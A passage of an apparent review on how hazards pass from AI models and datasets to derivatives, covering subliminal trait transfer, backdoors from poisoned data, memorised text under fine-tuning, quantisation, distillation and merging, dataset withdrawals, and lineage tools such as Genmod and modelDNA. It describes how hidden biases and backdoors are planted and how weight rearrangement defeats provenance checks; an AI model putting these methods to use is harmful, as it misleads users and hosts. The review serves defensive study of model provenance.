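A shared base model isn't always necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a method that takes an existing preference dataset, made up of paired answers with the better one marked, and selects pairs that together push a model towards a hidden bias. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subsets selected with a small OLMo model increased the intended trait in that model and in four unrelated ones.

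Every item in such a subset comes unchanged from a parent that may be entirely harmless. The hazard comes from how the items were selected, so neither reading them nor tracing them to their source would reveal it. A rule that extends flags from parents to derivatives would not flag the subset, because its parent is not flagged.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also transferred hidden preferences between model families. They found that the strength of these preferences depended on the share of affected items in the training data, not their number. Mixing such a dataset into a much larger clean one should therefore weaken the effect, but it would have done little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

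Researchers are still finding new ways for traits to pass between models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences can pass between models that handle images as well as text, although the strength of the effect varied with the model and the preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model acts as a judge, scoring the student's answers. The student trains only on its own answers but can still pick up a hidden trait of the judge. None of the four relations that Hugging Face records between models would cover the link between a judge and its student.

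### Text that a model has memorised

Many privacy and copyright complaints concern text that a model can repeat word for word. How much of that text a derivative can still repeat depends heavily on how it was made from its parent.

#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can hide memorised text and can also bring it back. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested this with 81 copyrighted books on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Their test on a fourth model, Llama-3.1-405B, is the most useful for studying what a derivative inherits, because Meta released both the base model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They measured the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in matching runs of at least five words, across 100 attempts per passage.

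The base model scored 92.0 per cent on this measure, while the instruction-tuned version scored only 10.5 to 24.5 per cent and so looked fairly clean. When the researchers fine-tuned that version further on novels by Haruki Murakami, the figure rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. The effect extended to two French novels, although the new training text was in English. A host that tested and cleared the instruction-tuned model would have been wrong to extend that clearance to models built from it.

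These percentages overstate how much continuous text the models reproduce. In the tests that trained the three commercial models on one author and checked for text by others, 76.6 per cent of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6 per cent were in runs of fifty or more. But the longest runs exceeded 460 words, which is hard to dismiss as coincidence.

The fine-tuning data also affects how much memorized text a model repeats. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, made the model reproduce about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had very little effect. The researchers think that text resembling a model's original training data makes it recall what it memorized. If so, two fine-tuned versions of the same parent may differ greatly in how much they repeat, and a rule that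 treats them alike will be wrong about one of them. The study's experiments cover only books, but it cites earlier work that found a similar effect for personal information.

#### Quantisation

In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) used Pythia, a family of research models with public training data and public lists of the passages each model has memorised. Sasi gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The table compares the quantised copies with the models at full or half precision.

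| Model size | Memorised passages kept at eight bits | Memorised passages kept at four bits | General ability kept at four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 97% | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million weights | 97% | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion weights | 99.5% | 72% | 96% |

Rounding to eight bits removed almost no memorised text. At four bits the models lost memorised text faster than general ability, but the largest still repeated most of what it had memorised. Sasi concludes that the surviving share grows with model size, although the figures fall before they rise. The share more closely follows the overall harm from rounding, shown in the last column, with less-harmed models keeping more text. Quantised models become popular because they still work well, so a host should expect popular ones to keep much of the parent's memorised text. The tests stop at a billion weights, so they can't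 give an exact share for a large modern model.

#### Distillation

Memorised text passes much less readily through distillation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-weight Pythia model on a million web passages and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-weight model. For comparison, they trained another model of the smaller size on the same passages without distillation. The teacher could complete 0.33 per cent of the passages word for word, the small model trained without distillation 0.17 per cent and the distilled model 0.07 per cent.

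The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not, and the student could repeat only 18 of them, or 0.9 per cent. A second student, trained on text the teacher had written but without the teacher's probabilities, could repeat 50. Both students memorised about the same amount overall, mostly repetitive passages that a small model easily memorises without a teacher.

Because the students trained on the same million passages or on the teacher's continuations of them, these figures don't isolate what passes to a student that never encounters the parent's data. In a further run that comes closer to doing so, the researchers removed the 706 passages that the first student had memorised and distilled a new student from the same teacher. The teacher could repeat nearly all of the 706, but the new student memorised only four passages, none of them among those removed.

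That result may not hold for every kind of distillation. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) used artificial datasets of random items, where a model can know an answer only by memorising it. Some students recovered answers they had never seen, using the teacher's probabilities for other items. Borkar and colleagues also cite an earlier study of translation models in which students usually inherited what their teachers had memorised. If a complaint is about repeated text, a distilled model is therefore worth testing, but there is little reason to presume that it repeats whatever its teacher did.

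#### Merging

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, merged fine-tuned language models and looked at three kinds of unwanted knowledge: misleading shortcuts, social biases and memorised training data. Knowledge that the original models shared grew stronger in the merged model, while knowledge that only one of them had usually faded.

People often merge models that descend from the same base. Text that only one of the models memorised during fine-tuning would then tend to fade, but text memorised by the base would probably remain because both models share it. A host could therefore treat a merge differently depending on whether the flag concerns one of the merged models or their shared base.

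### Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start

Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data before a parent model exists. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines models trained on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. Its central finding is that this filtering gives openly released models a safeguard that resists tampering. People who later fine-tune such a model have trouble restoring the missing knowledge.

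Instruction tuning taught Llama not to repeat the copyrighted books but left them in the weights, and one more round of fine-tuning brought much of the text back. Filtering, by contrast, keeps a model from learning the filtered material, so a fine-tuner has to supply it. The protection should therefore carry over to most derivatives, which makes a filtered parent a better starting point than one that has only learned to refuse. However, a user can still put a dangerous document into the prompt, and filtering a future model does nothing about the derivatives of one already released.

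Filtering also works better against some hazards than others. Expertise in a dangerous subject presumably draws on many documents, so a filter that misses a few may still be mostly effective. As few as 250 documents may be enough to create a backdoor, and Hu and colleagues note that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents to prevent this. Filtering by content is even less effective against subliminal learning, where the training data may contain only numbers.

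### Which derivatives the evidence puts under suspicion

Several of these results show that a derivative can look clean and still be unsafe. The poisoned agents passed ordinary tests, and the instruction-tuned Llama repeated little training text until it was fine-tuned again. In the distillation experiments, inspecting the training data would have revealed neither the backdoor nor the tendency to cheat. Clearing a derivative because it looks clean is riskiest when its parent was flagged for planted behaviour.

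Other results show that derivatives don't always inherit what their parents carry. The letter-counting skill didn't pass to a student built on a different base model, and the student distilled without the 706 memorised passages repeated none of them. Knowledge held by only one of two merged models usually faded. Removing all such derivatives because of their parents would withdraw many that carry little or none of the hazard.

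The experiments also suggest that the model a derivative started from is a better guide to its closeness to a flagged parent than the number of steps between them. A quantised copy deserves much of the suspicion that falls on its parent. A student distilled directly from the flagged model is usually more distant if it started from an unrelated base, but the host should treat it as closer if it shares the teacher's base. To apply this, lineage records would have to name both the model that a student started from and the model that produced its training data.

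In the table, "untested" means that none of the experiments above covers that combination.

| Route | Planted behaviour or trait | Memorised text | Dangerous skill or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on flagged data | Persists: 250 documents were enough (Souly and colleagues) | Persists in the base model (Liu and colleagues) | Filtering first keeps knowledge out (*Deep Ignorance*) |
| Selecting a subset | Can arise even from a harmless parent (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*) | Untested | Untested |
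| Fine-tuning | Persisted in agents (Hu and colleagues); faded slowly in another test (Souly and colleagues) | Can fade from view and return (Liu and colleagues) | Filtered knowledge is hard to restore (*Deep Ignorance*); otherwise untested |
| Quantisation | Untested | Persists at eight bits; partly fades at four (Sasi) | Untested |
| Merging | Shortcuts and biases usually fade unless shared (Zaman and colleagues); backdoors untested | Usually fades unless shared (Zaman and colleagues) | Untested |
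| Distillation, same base | Partly persists (Dubiński and colleagues) | Untested | Harmless test skills partly persist (Dubiński and colleagues) |
| Distillation, different base | Usually fades, with exceptions (Draganov and colleagues) | Mostly fades (Borkar and colleagues) | A harmless test skill did not pass (Dubiński and colleagues) |

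## What happened to withdrawn datasets: citation and use studies

To learn which derivatives people keep using after the parent dataset is withdrawn, researchers have read papers that cite withdrawn datasets. Experiments can measure what passes to a derivative, but not which derivatives will stay in use. The main study, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), covers nearly 1,000 papers on three datasets of faces and people.

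### DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M

In 2016, researchers at Duke University released DukeMTMC, a dataset of video of people on campus, for testing software that follows a person from one camera to the next. The same year, Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million images of people described as celebrities, though many were fairly ordinary people. The people in both datasets had not given their consent. In 2019, critics and journalists drew attention to this and to the use of the data by companies with ties to mass surveillance. The creators took both datasets down that April.

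To find out who went on using the data, Peng and colleagues listed the derivatives of each dataset, collected papers that cited the parent or one of its better-known derivatives, and sampled a fifth of those papers. They added 400 papers on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older face dataset that stayed available. Peng then recorded whether each of the 946 papers in the combined sample used a parent, a derivative or neither. This step matters because many papers cite a dataset without using it. Only 152 of the 400 LFW papers used LFW or a derivative.

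The table shows uses in papers from 2020, the first full year after the withdrawals. The last row covers earlier years and is calculated from the same study's counts.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| Through the original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Through derived datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Through models trained on it | 0 | 26 |
| Original's share of uses before 2020 | 12% | 51% |

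Scaling up from a one-fifth sample gives roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in one year. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers kept finding derivatives that were not on their list.

Most users of DukeMTMC had never worked with the original, so taking it down changed little for them. With MS-Celeb-1M, the original's share of uses fell from about half to a fifth. The withdrawal may have caused the drop, or the newer derivatives may have been more convenient.

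In an earlier paper, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team of Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its withdrawal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. They first dated the withdrawal to June 2019, when one of the creators apologised, and later corrected this to April. All 135 papers appeared after both dates. The 73 uses in the table are a sample from 2020 alone and probably overlap with the 135, so adding the two figures would count some papers twice.

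A paper published in 2020 doesn't prove that its authors ignored the withdrawal, since they may have started work before April 2019 or already submitted the paper. But some people clearly knew. One Reddit user mentioned the privacy investigation into DukeMTMC and asked in the same post where else to download the data.

The way the creators withdrew the datasets did little to discourage further use. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". The apology for DukeMTMC appeared in Duke's student newspaper, while the dataset's web address just stopped working. Neither creator asked people to stop using the data. Microsoft's licence had forbidden anyone to pass on the dataset or its derivatives, but the licence disappeared from the web along with the dataset. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing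 code, with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Three kept the original restriction to non-commercial use, nine had licences that allow commercial use, and nine had no licence.

#### Would a wider withdrawal have worked?

Two datasets derived from DukeMTMC, DukeMTMC-ReID and DukeMTMC-VideoReID, account for 68 of the 73 uses in 2020, so extending the withdrawal to just these two would have covered most of the use. Both consist of cropped footage from the original, so they show the same people, who hadn't consented to being in the original or the derived datasets. The case for withdrawing them along with the original is strong and straightforward. The researchers found no surviving copy of the original DukeMTMC, so these two derivatives were the main way to get the footage.

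MS-Celeb-1M is a harder case. Copies of the original were still on Academic Torrents and Archive.org, and nearly half of the dataset's uses in 2020 were through models trained on it, which contain no photographs. Whether those models wrong the people pictured depends on the objection. An objection to strangers sharing the photographs mostly doesn't apply to the models, but an objection to companies using the photographs to build face recognition applies to them directly.

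Five derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M had fewer errors than the original but did not address consent, the reason for the flag. Other derivatives added new problems. Of the 41 derivatives of all three datasets, seven came with new labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness", and 21 made a new and potentially troubling application possible. One of these 21 drew face masks onto the pictures in LFW, to help software recognise people who cover their faces. LFW was never withdrawn, so a rule that flags derivatives only when their source dataset is flagged would have missed this one.

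Peng and colleagues initially wanted derived datasets to be found and taken down too. In their later paper, they put more weight on notice and permission. They say creators should try to make a withdrawal visible wherever derivatives remain, and can require permission for any kind of derivative that isn't on an approved list. That seems the better advice for the future, although it does nothing about derivatives that already exist.

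### Tiny Images and its labelled subsets

Tiny Images was a collection of 80 million web pictures, each 32 pixels square. Its creators gathered them automatically using words from WordNet, a large dictionary database that includes many slurs. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the labels included racist and misogynist terms, and that phrases such as "rape suspect" were attached to pictures of real people. The creators withdrew the dataset, explained why, and asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies. They didn't try to clean it because the pictures were too small for anyone to identify the offensive ones reliably.

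CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the most popular test datasets in computer vision, are relabeled subsets of Tiny Images with 60,000 pictures each. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, point out that both stayed in use without any systematic check of whether they shared the problems of Tiny Images.

Keeping CIFAR-10 still looks like the right decision. Its ten categories are things like frogs, ships and lorries, so the slurs are gone. Offensive pictures could remain, but CIFAR-10 is small enough to check by hand, unlike its parent dataset, whose creators couldn't repair it. At five seconds a picture, checking CIFAR-10's 60,000 pictures would take about 83 hours, while checking the parent's 80 million would take more than 50 years of full-time work.

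The case for keeping CIFAR-100 is weaker than the case for keeping CIFAR-10. Five of its hundred categories are babies, boys, girls, men and women, about 3,000 pictures in all. Prabhu and Birhane had also objected that nobody in Tiny Images had agreed to be there, and relabelling the pictures doesn't address that. Most of the faces would be hard to recognise in such small pictures, which weakens the privacy objection without removing it. Dropping the five categories would have been an obvious compromise. A blanket rule would have withdrawn both datasets, mostly because of labels that neither contains, even though a great many published results rely on them as a standard test.

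According to Luccioni and colleagues, up to a tenth of the test images in the CIFAR datasets have duplicates in the training set, so a model can score well on them by memorising. Other researchers replaced the duplicates and published a corrected version called ciFAIR, but many people kept using the original. Nobody had withdrawn it, and there was no central place to announce the problem.

Tiny Images was withdrawn with a clear notice asking people to stop using it, but Luccioni and colleagues report that it, too, was still circulating and in use. They didn't count uses as Peng and colleagues did for DukeMTMC, so it is unknown whether the notice reduced use more than silence would have.

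### A standard procedure for withdrawal

Luccioni and colleagues looked at six withdrawals and proposed a standard way of handling them, which they call a deprecation framework. Whoever is responsible for the dataset publishes a report with six parts:

1. the reasons for the withdrawal
2. a plan for carrying it out and limiting the damage, including which derivatives it affects
3. a way to appeal
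4. a timeline
5. rules for who may still have access afterwards
6. a check by conferences, which would ask authors to affirm that they haven't used withdrawn data

Each dataset would have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent reference like those used for journal articles. The DOI stays the same when the information attached to it changes, so it can still lead to the report after the data is gone. A central repository, run by a major conference or professional body, would hold all the reports.

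The paper works through an invented example, a dataset of six million faces called FaceFeels. The lab that made it has kept the email address of everyone who downloaded it, and writes to ask them all to stop using it. Users have 30 days to appeal, for instance to ask for more time, and the lab answers within 15 days. The lab also asks another site to take down its copy and post a notice. Afterwards the lab keeps one copy, which researchers can apply to use for auditing but not for training face recognition.

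The framework effectively leaves creators to decide case by case which derivatives "are impacted and should potentially also be deprecated". This would have suited Tiny Images, whose creators could have explained what their decision meant for the CIFAR datasets. It works less well when creators don't know what people have built. Peng and colleagues searched the literature for derivatives but knew of no systematic way to find them all. The 30-day notice in the example would be far too long for a dataset flagged over abuse images, as LAION-5B was, although the framework allows for urgent cases.

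Adoption has been patchy. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* reports that there was still no standard process in 2024, and recommends much the same report and permanent page. Some parts of a process did exist. Kaggle and Hugging Face could issue DOIs for datasets, and Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their data, had a warning on its Tiny Images page against using the dataset. Luccioni and colleagues mention that its notice about MS-Celeb-1M also reached other catalogues, including Google Dataset Search. It is less clear how widely conferences adopted the check on authors. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, already had ethics guidelines on the use of datasets in 2021, but guidelines require less of authors than a signed statement would.

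### Medical datasets on Kaggle

The most recent evidence concerns bad data on Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts more than 550,000 user-uploaded datasets. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) audited two of these datasets in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*. Both are tables of what look like patient records, one for predicting strokes and one for diabetes. Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. The tables also contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual in real medical records. In the February preprint, the researchers said the data were likely "simulated or fabricated" (quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup*, 2026), but the published abstract says only that they could not verify the data's authenticity.

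The preprint found 124 published papers with models built on the two tables, and the final version (June 2026) counts 125. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cites one. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, researchers had built 11 others into computer or phone tools, and two stroke risk calculators were still online.

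The models also appear in 86 review articles. Adrian Barnett, one of the auditors, calls this a "laundering effect" in Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, because few readers of a review go back to check the data behind each study. Researchers have also used the datasets' popularity to defend their work. When the auditors criticised one paper, its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 others that had used the same dataset. In July 2026 a new preprint justified using the stroke table on the grounds that more than 100 articles had used it, a figure taken from the audit.

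Some papers described their data in ways that would have made it impossible to trace. They variously attributed the stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization and health records from the consultancy McKinsey. A host relying on what makers declare would have sorted these models into several families and suspected none of them.

#### The removal in July 2026

Gibson and Barnett wanted Kaggle to remove both tables. Kaggle refused, saying that the tables didn't break its terms and that artificial data is legitimate for testing and developing software. Kaggle has a point, since an invented table of patients does no harm in a programming class. A prominent warning that the patients may not be real would deal with much of the problem, but people who encounter the data only through a model or a review would need to see it too.

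In July 2026, Kaggle removed a different stroke dataset, a set of face photographs called "Facial droop and facial paralysis image". Researchers had trained software on it to detect strokes. Many of the photographs showed people with Bell's palsy, a different condition, and others showed celebrities, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, Barnett had told Kaggle months before the removal that the dataset was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle left it up. He also matched four of the photographs to an article in a Canadian dental journal and alerted the journal. Kaggle took the dataset down after the journal complained about copyright.

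The official reason for the removal, a copyright complaint, had little to do with the main hazard. Someone applying the complaint to a derivative could delete the journal's photographs and upload the rest again, which would resolve the complaint but leave a dataset that is still useless for detecting strokes. The original page now returns an error with no explanation, and Kaggle sends its reasons to the person who uploaded the data. The 2019 withdrawals went roughly the same way.

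The stroke table from the audit stayed online, and researchers kept training models on it. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles based on the two audited tables, or about one in 18, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson and Barnett work.

Gibson and colleagues hold that models based "solely" on unreliable data should never directly inform patient care. A blanket rule against clinical use is easy to defend for these models. If the patients in the data may not exist, there is no reason to trust the model's predictions about real patients. Anyone with real records to test it on could use them to train a better model. A model trained partly on sound data deserves a closer look.

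#### When a publisher follows the chain

Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, went much further in another Kaggle case. In 2019 a retired engineer downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children from websites, labelled half of them autistic and shared them on Kaggle. No one had confirmed the diagnoses, and the families had probably not agreed. Kaggle removed the dataset in 2022 for breaking its terms, but the engineer put it on Google Drive, and two other users had apparent copies on Kaggle.

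The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* reports that in late 2025, after concerns about two papers, the publisher searched its whole catalogue for work that used any version of the dataset. It decided to retract all 38 publications it found and to withdraw the text of 37 of them. The reporters also found at least 90 publications that cited a version. The copies on Kaggle disappeared only after the reporters contacted Google, three years after the original disappeared. By March 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had attached warnings to 25 articles, while several papers from other publishers remained online without a retraction.

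The blanket approach was reasonable here because all these models had learned from the same unverified labels. The same publisher said it would decide case by case for the two audited tables. The difference is hard to justify on scientific grounds, since nobody can verify the tables either, but the photographs of children added a privacy problem that the tables don't have. In both cases, retracting a paper doesn't remove the model it describes from wherever its makers have put it.

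### What citation counts miss

A company that trains a product on a withdrawn dataset has no reason to publish a paper about it, and a private copy leaves no trace. Luccioni and colleagues warn about both problems. Peng and colleagues looked for hints of commercial use in online discussions and found 14 posts asking whether people could sell models trained on non-commercial data. One reply claimed that nearly everyone assumes they can, "because it would be extremely inconvenient" otherwise. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that published research is only part of the use, and perhaps not the part that matters most for surveillance.

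Even in published research, it can be hard to tell which data a paper used. In a separate check of 446 references to datasets, Peng and colleagues couldn't identify the dataset in 42 cases and had difficulty in about 50 more.

The counts have no proper comparison group either. Research on recognising people was popular, so DukeMTMC's derivatives might have had many more users in 2020 if the original had stayed up. The figures show that people kept using the data after it was withdrawn, but withdrawal may still have reduced that use. A year-by-year comparison with similar datasets that stayed available would help to settle this.

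Counts of uses also don't distinguish between a surveillance company improving its product and a student repeating an old experiment. They would include auditors studying what went wrong with a withdrawn dataset. The counts show almost nothing about people who obeyed the withdrawal. One student on Reddit was stuck without DukeMTMC while writing a thesis on recognising people across cameras, a field in which, by the student's account, every paper used the dataset. If someone in that position gives up or changes topic, it doesn't show up in citations.

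## Lineage records and tests of descent

Peng and colleagues had to search the research literature by hand to find derivatives of withdrawn datasets. Genmod, a public tool released in November 2025 by CNIL, the French data protection authority, now does part of that work for models on Hugging Face. A user who enters a model's name gets its ancestors (the models it came from) and its descendants (the models made from it). CNIL is mainly concerned about personal data that models have memorised. When a model turns out to contain somebody's data, Genmod can list the related models that may also contain it.

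### How Genmod builds a family tree

Genmod relies on what makers have declared and doesn't examine the models themselves. It works in four steps.

1. CNIL downloads Hugging Face's public table of models and datasets. According to Berkouk and Charles, each row includes the publisher's pseudonym, the publication date, the licence and the number of downloads.
2. Software looks up each model's declared parents. CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*, a guide to the tool, covers the same four relations that Hugging Face records. These have tags such as "base_model:finetune:" followed by the parent's name, which the tool presumably reads.
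3. The software joins the links into one graph.
4. For each search, it follows the links up and down from the chosen model and lists what it finds, with the most downloaded models first.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* used the same kind of metadata to draw a family tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1. The tree had 147 members in 2025, including the original. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct children, 5 of them fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of these, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, but the tree still ran to five generations. If someone flagged Granite 3.1, a host would have 146 derivatives to consider. The host could use the tree to identify the 13 quantised copies as the most likely to share the hazard, but could learn little from it about the rest.

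CNIL's *AI* (2026) announced a new version of Genmod in August and reports that a search with no depth limit now takes around twenty seconds on average. The tool also has an English interface, a progress display and a queue for busy periods.

The most useful change is that CNIL now rebuilds the graph every week and shows the date of the data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports 2.9 million by July 2026. That is a net gain of about 20,000 a week, so without updates, Genmod's original graph would have lacked several hundred thousand models by the following summer.

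The table is personal data because each row can identify the person who published the model. Berkouk and Charles told publishers they could ask CNIL to correct or delete their data. A deletion could cut a model's descendants off from its ancestors in the tree.

### How much of the graph is on record

More than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to a measurement that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Some have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch, but the records don't show which. Hugging Face neither requires makers to name a parent nor checks the names they give.

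When a model's maker does not declare its parent, a search from the parent will miss the model and everything built from it. If makers declared the parents of 70 per cent of models, independently of each other, a search from a flagged model would find 70 per cent of its children, 49 per cent of its grandchildren and 34 per cent of its great-grandchildren. Most use is closer to the source, though, as Longpre and colleagues estimate that models at least two derivations from the original account for 7 per cent of downloads.

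Records of training data are incomplete too, even when a search includes a model's ancestors. Jewitt and colleagues took the models that had at least one "like" from a user, added their ancestors, and looked for a named dataset anywhere in each model's line of descent. They found one for 39,942 of 152,246 models, or 26 per cent. For most of these models, a host still cannot tell whether they descend from a flagged dataset.

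The declarations also contain errors. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 distinct dataset names and could not match 2,321 of them to a dataset on Hugging Face. Makers often leave out part of the name, such as the publisher. A withdrawn dataset would presumably fail to match too, although a host would need its name after it was flagged. Different fields can also give conflicting parents for a model. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes a way to reduce such conflicts by reading the fields in a fixed order, starting with the base-model tags.

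Users are unlikely to catch many of these mistakes. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which 40.0 per cent of model publishers and 45.3 per cent of model users named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing lineage. Both groups checked a claimed base model by its metadata and the publisher's reputation rather than by technical inspection.

#### Filling the gaps automatically

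Software can guess some of the missing details. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models. More than half the entries for the licence were empty, as were more than half of those for the method used to make a model from its parent. To fill the gaps, they used configuration files, which a program needs to load a model. Derivatives often drop general text-generation settings from these files and add settings for a particular task or for quantisation. A program trained on these patterns and the models' tags predicted the missing entries.

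Those predictions raised the number of chains with a traceable method of derivation from 31,795 to 131,788. But they concern how a maker changed a parent, and the prediction method doesn't find undeclared parents. It also always gives an answer, however thin the evidence, so a host should use it to decide what to check first, not what to withdraw.

#### Licences and notices along the chain

A licence can't replace a lineage record, because it often changes between a parent model and its child. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 320,065 parent-child pairs and found different licences in 14.98 per cent of them. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. But when the licence on a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions on use. Ajibode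 and colleagues classed 34.8 per cent of the licence sequences they could observe as incompatible, and 36.8 per cent after filling in missing licences.

Copyright notices could serve as a second record of descent, since common open-source licences require people to keep them, but people seldom do. Jewitt and colleagues looked at datasets and models that came with a full licence and notice. Only 27.59 per cent of the models trained on such datasets kept the dataset's notice, and only 5.75 per cent of the applications that used such models kept the model's.

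Derived models also have less documentation of other kinds. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that a derived model's card, the page that describes it, was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30 per cent of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

### Records that software can read

In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) tried tracing a flag by hand. They started from PLIP, a model trained on Twitter posts and 32,000 images from LAION-5B to link pathology images to text. They read papers and model cards to find out who had built on PLIP, and identified four published medical models. Each candidate took at least two hours to check, and the whole search took more than 60 hours.

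To avoid such searches, they propose a "unified model record". A contributor describes a model in a structured text file that lists the datasets and models used to build it. If the model takes most of its design from an existing one, its record can inherit entries from the parent's record, which saves work and reduces copying errors. Each record has a version number so that later changes can reach the derivatives' records. A central index holds the public records, and companies can link private ones to it. When someone flags a model, software would follow the links to everything built on it and warn the owners.

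The format improves on a model card because a program can search it without interpreting free text. Getting people to write the records is difficult. In 2024 the public collection had just over 50. Wang and colleagues hope that volunteers will maintain the rest, as they do for software packages, and that hosts will generate records automatically when makers upload models.

Lineage is easier to trace in ordinary software because its tools rely on dependency records. A programmer lists the packages that a program depends on, and an installer uses that list to fetch them. But a fine-tuned model runs even if its parent isn't named. Adapters are an exception, because their users have to know which model to load them into.

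A software bill of materials uses such information to list a program's components, their origins and their licences. Jewitt and colleagues describe two standards that now extend to AI. SPDX, a widely used format, is gaining profiles for datasets, models and the relationships between them. CycloneDX has a machine-learning version that treats a model as a component with its own origin and licence obligations. These formats let developers record a parent, but a scanner can't fill in a parent that nobody has named. Data-protection duties may give developers a stronger reason to keep such records, since CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* requires those who pool training data from several sources to keep it traceable.

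### Comparing weights

When records are missing or in dispute, a tester can compare the models themselves. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how much the weights vary within each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns across layers. That figure has to be judged against the usual correlation between unrelated models, which Bin Adil and Aamir put at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it.

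Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a free tool, with such disputes in mind. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of the full 15 gigabytes in about two minutes. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape and compares the results with samples from 37 base models. Its measures include the similarity of the sampled weights, which fine-tuning barely changes, and the layer-by-layer pattern from the Pangu dispute. The tool reports a match only if it estimates a probability of at least 90 per cent.

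In a test on real models with well-documented parents, it chose the right parent for all 13 derivatives and reported no match for any of 107 unrelated pairs. These samples are so small that, by the usual 95 per cent standard, the false-match rate could be as high as nearly 3 per cent and the miss rate as high as about 20 per cent. A full scan compares each model with all 37 bases, so a false-match rate of even one in a thousand per comparison would wrongly link about 3.6 per cent of models that have no parent in the database.

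The tool missed the parent of SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. For one heavily compressed copy, it ranked the true parent first but returned no verdict. It can't detect distillation, because a student model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also defeat three of the four kinds of comparison by rearranging the model's weights without changing its behaviour.

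#### Working out what went into a merge

The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merged model. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions, at least approximately. The samples therefore combine in the same proportions:

merged model ≈ a₁ × parent 1 + a₂ × parent 2 + …, where the proportions add up to 1

The parents usually descend from one base and are almost identical, so fitting this equation directly gives unreliable results. Bin Adil and Aamir first subtract the base from the merged model and each parent. This leaves the changes made by each parent's fine-tuning, which differ enough for the tool to tell them apart. The maker of Monarch-7B had published its proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

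For merged models, the tool's shares provide the link weights that a weighted lineage needs. But a parent with a share of 0.30 doesn't necessarily have a 30 per cent chance of passing on its hazard. The user also has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left another model's true parent off the list, the tool gave a grandparent a share of 0.44.

### Statistical tests of independence

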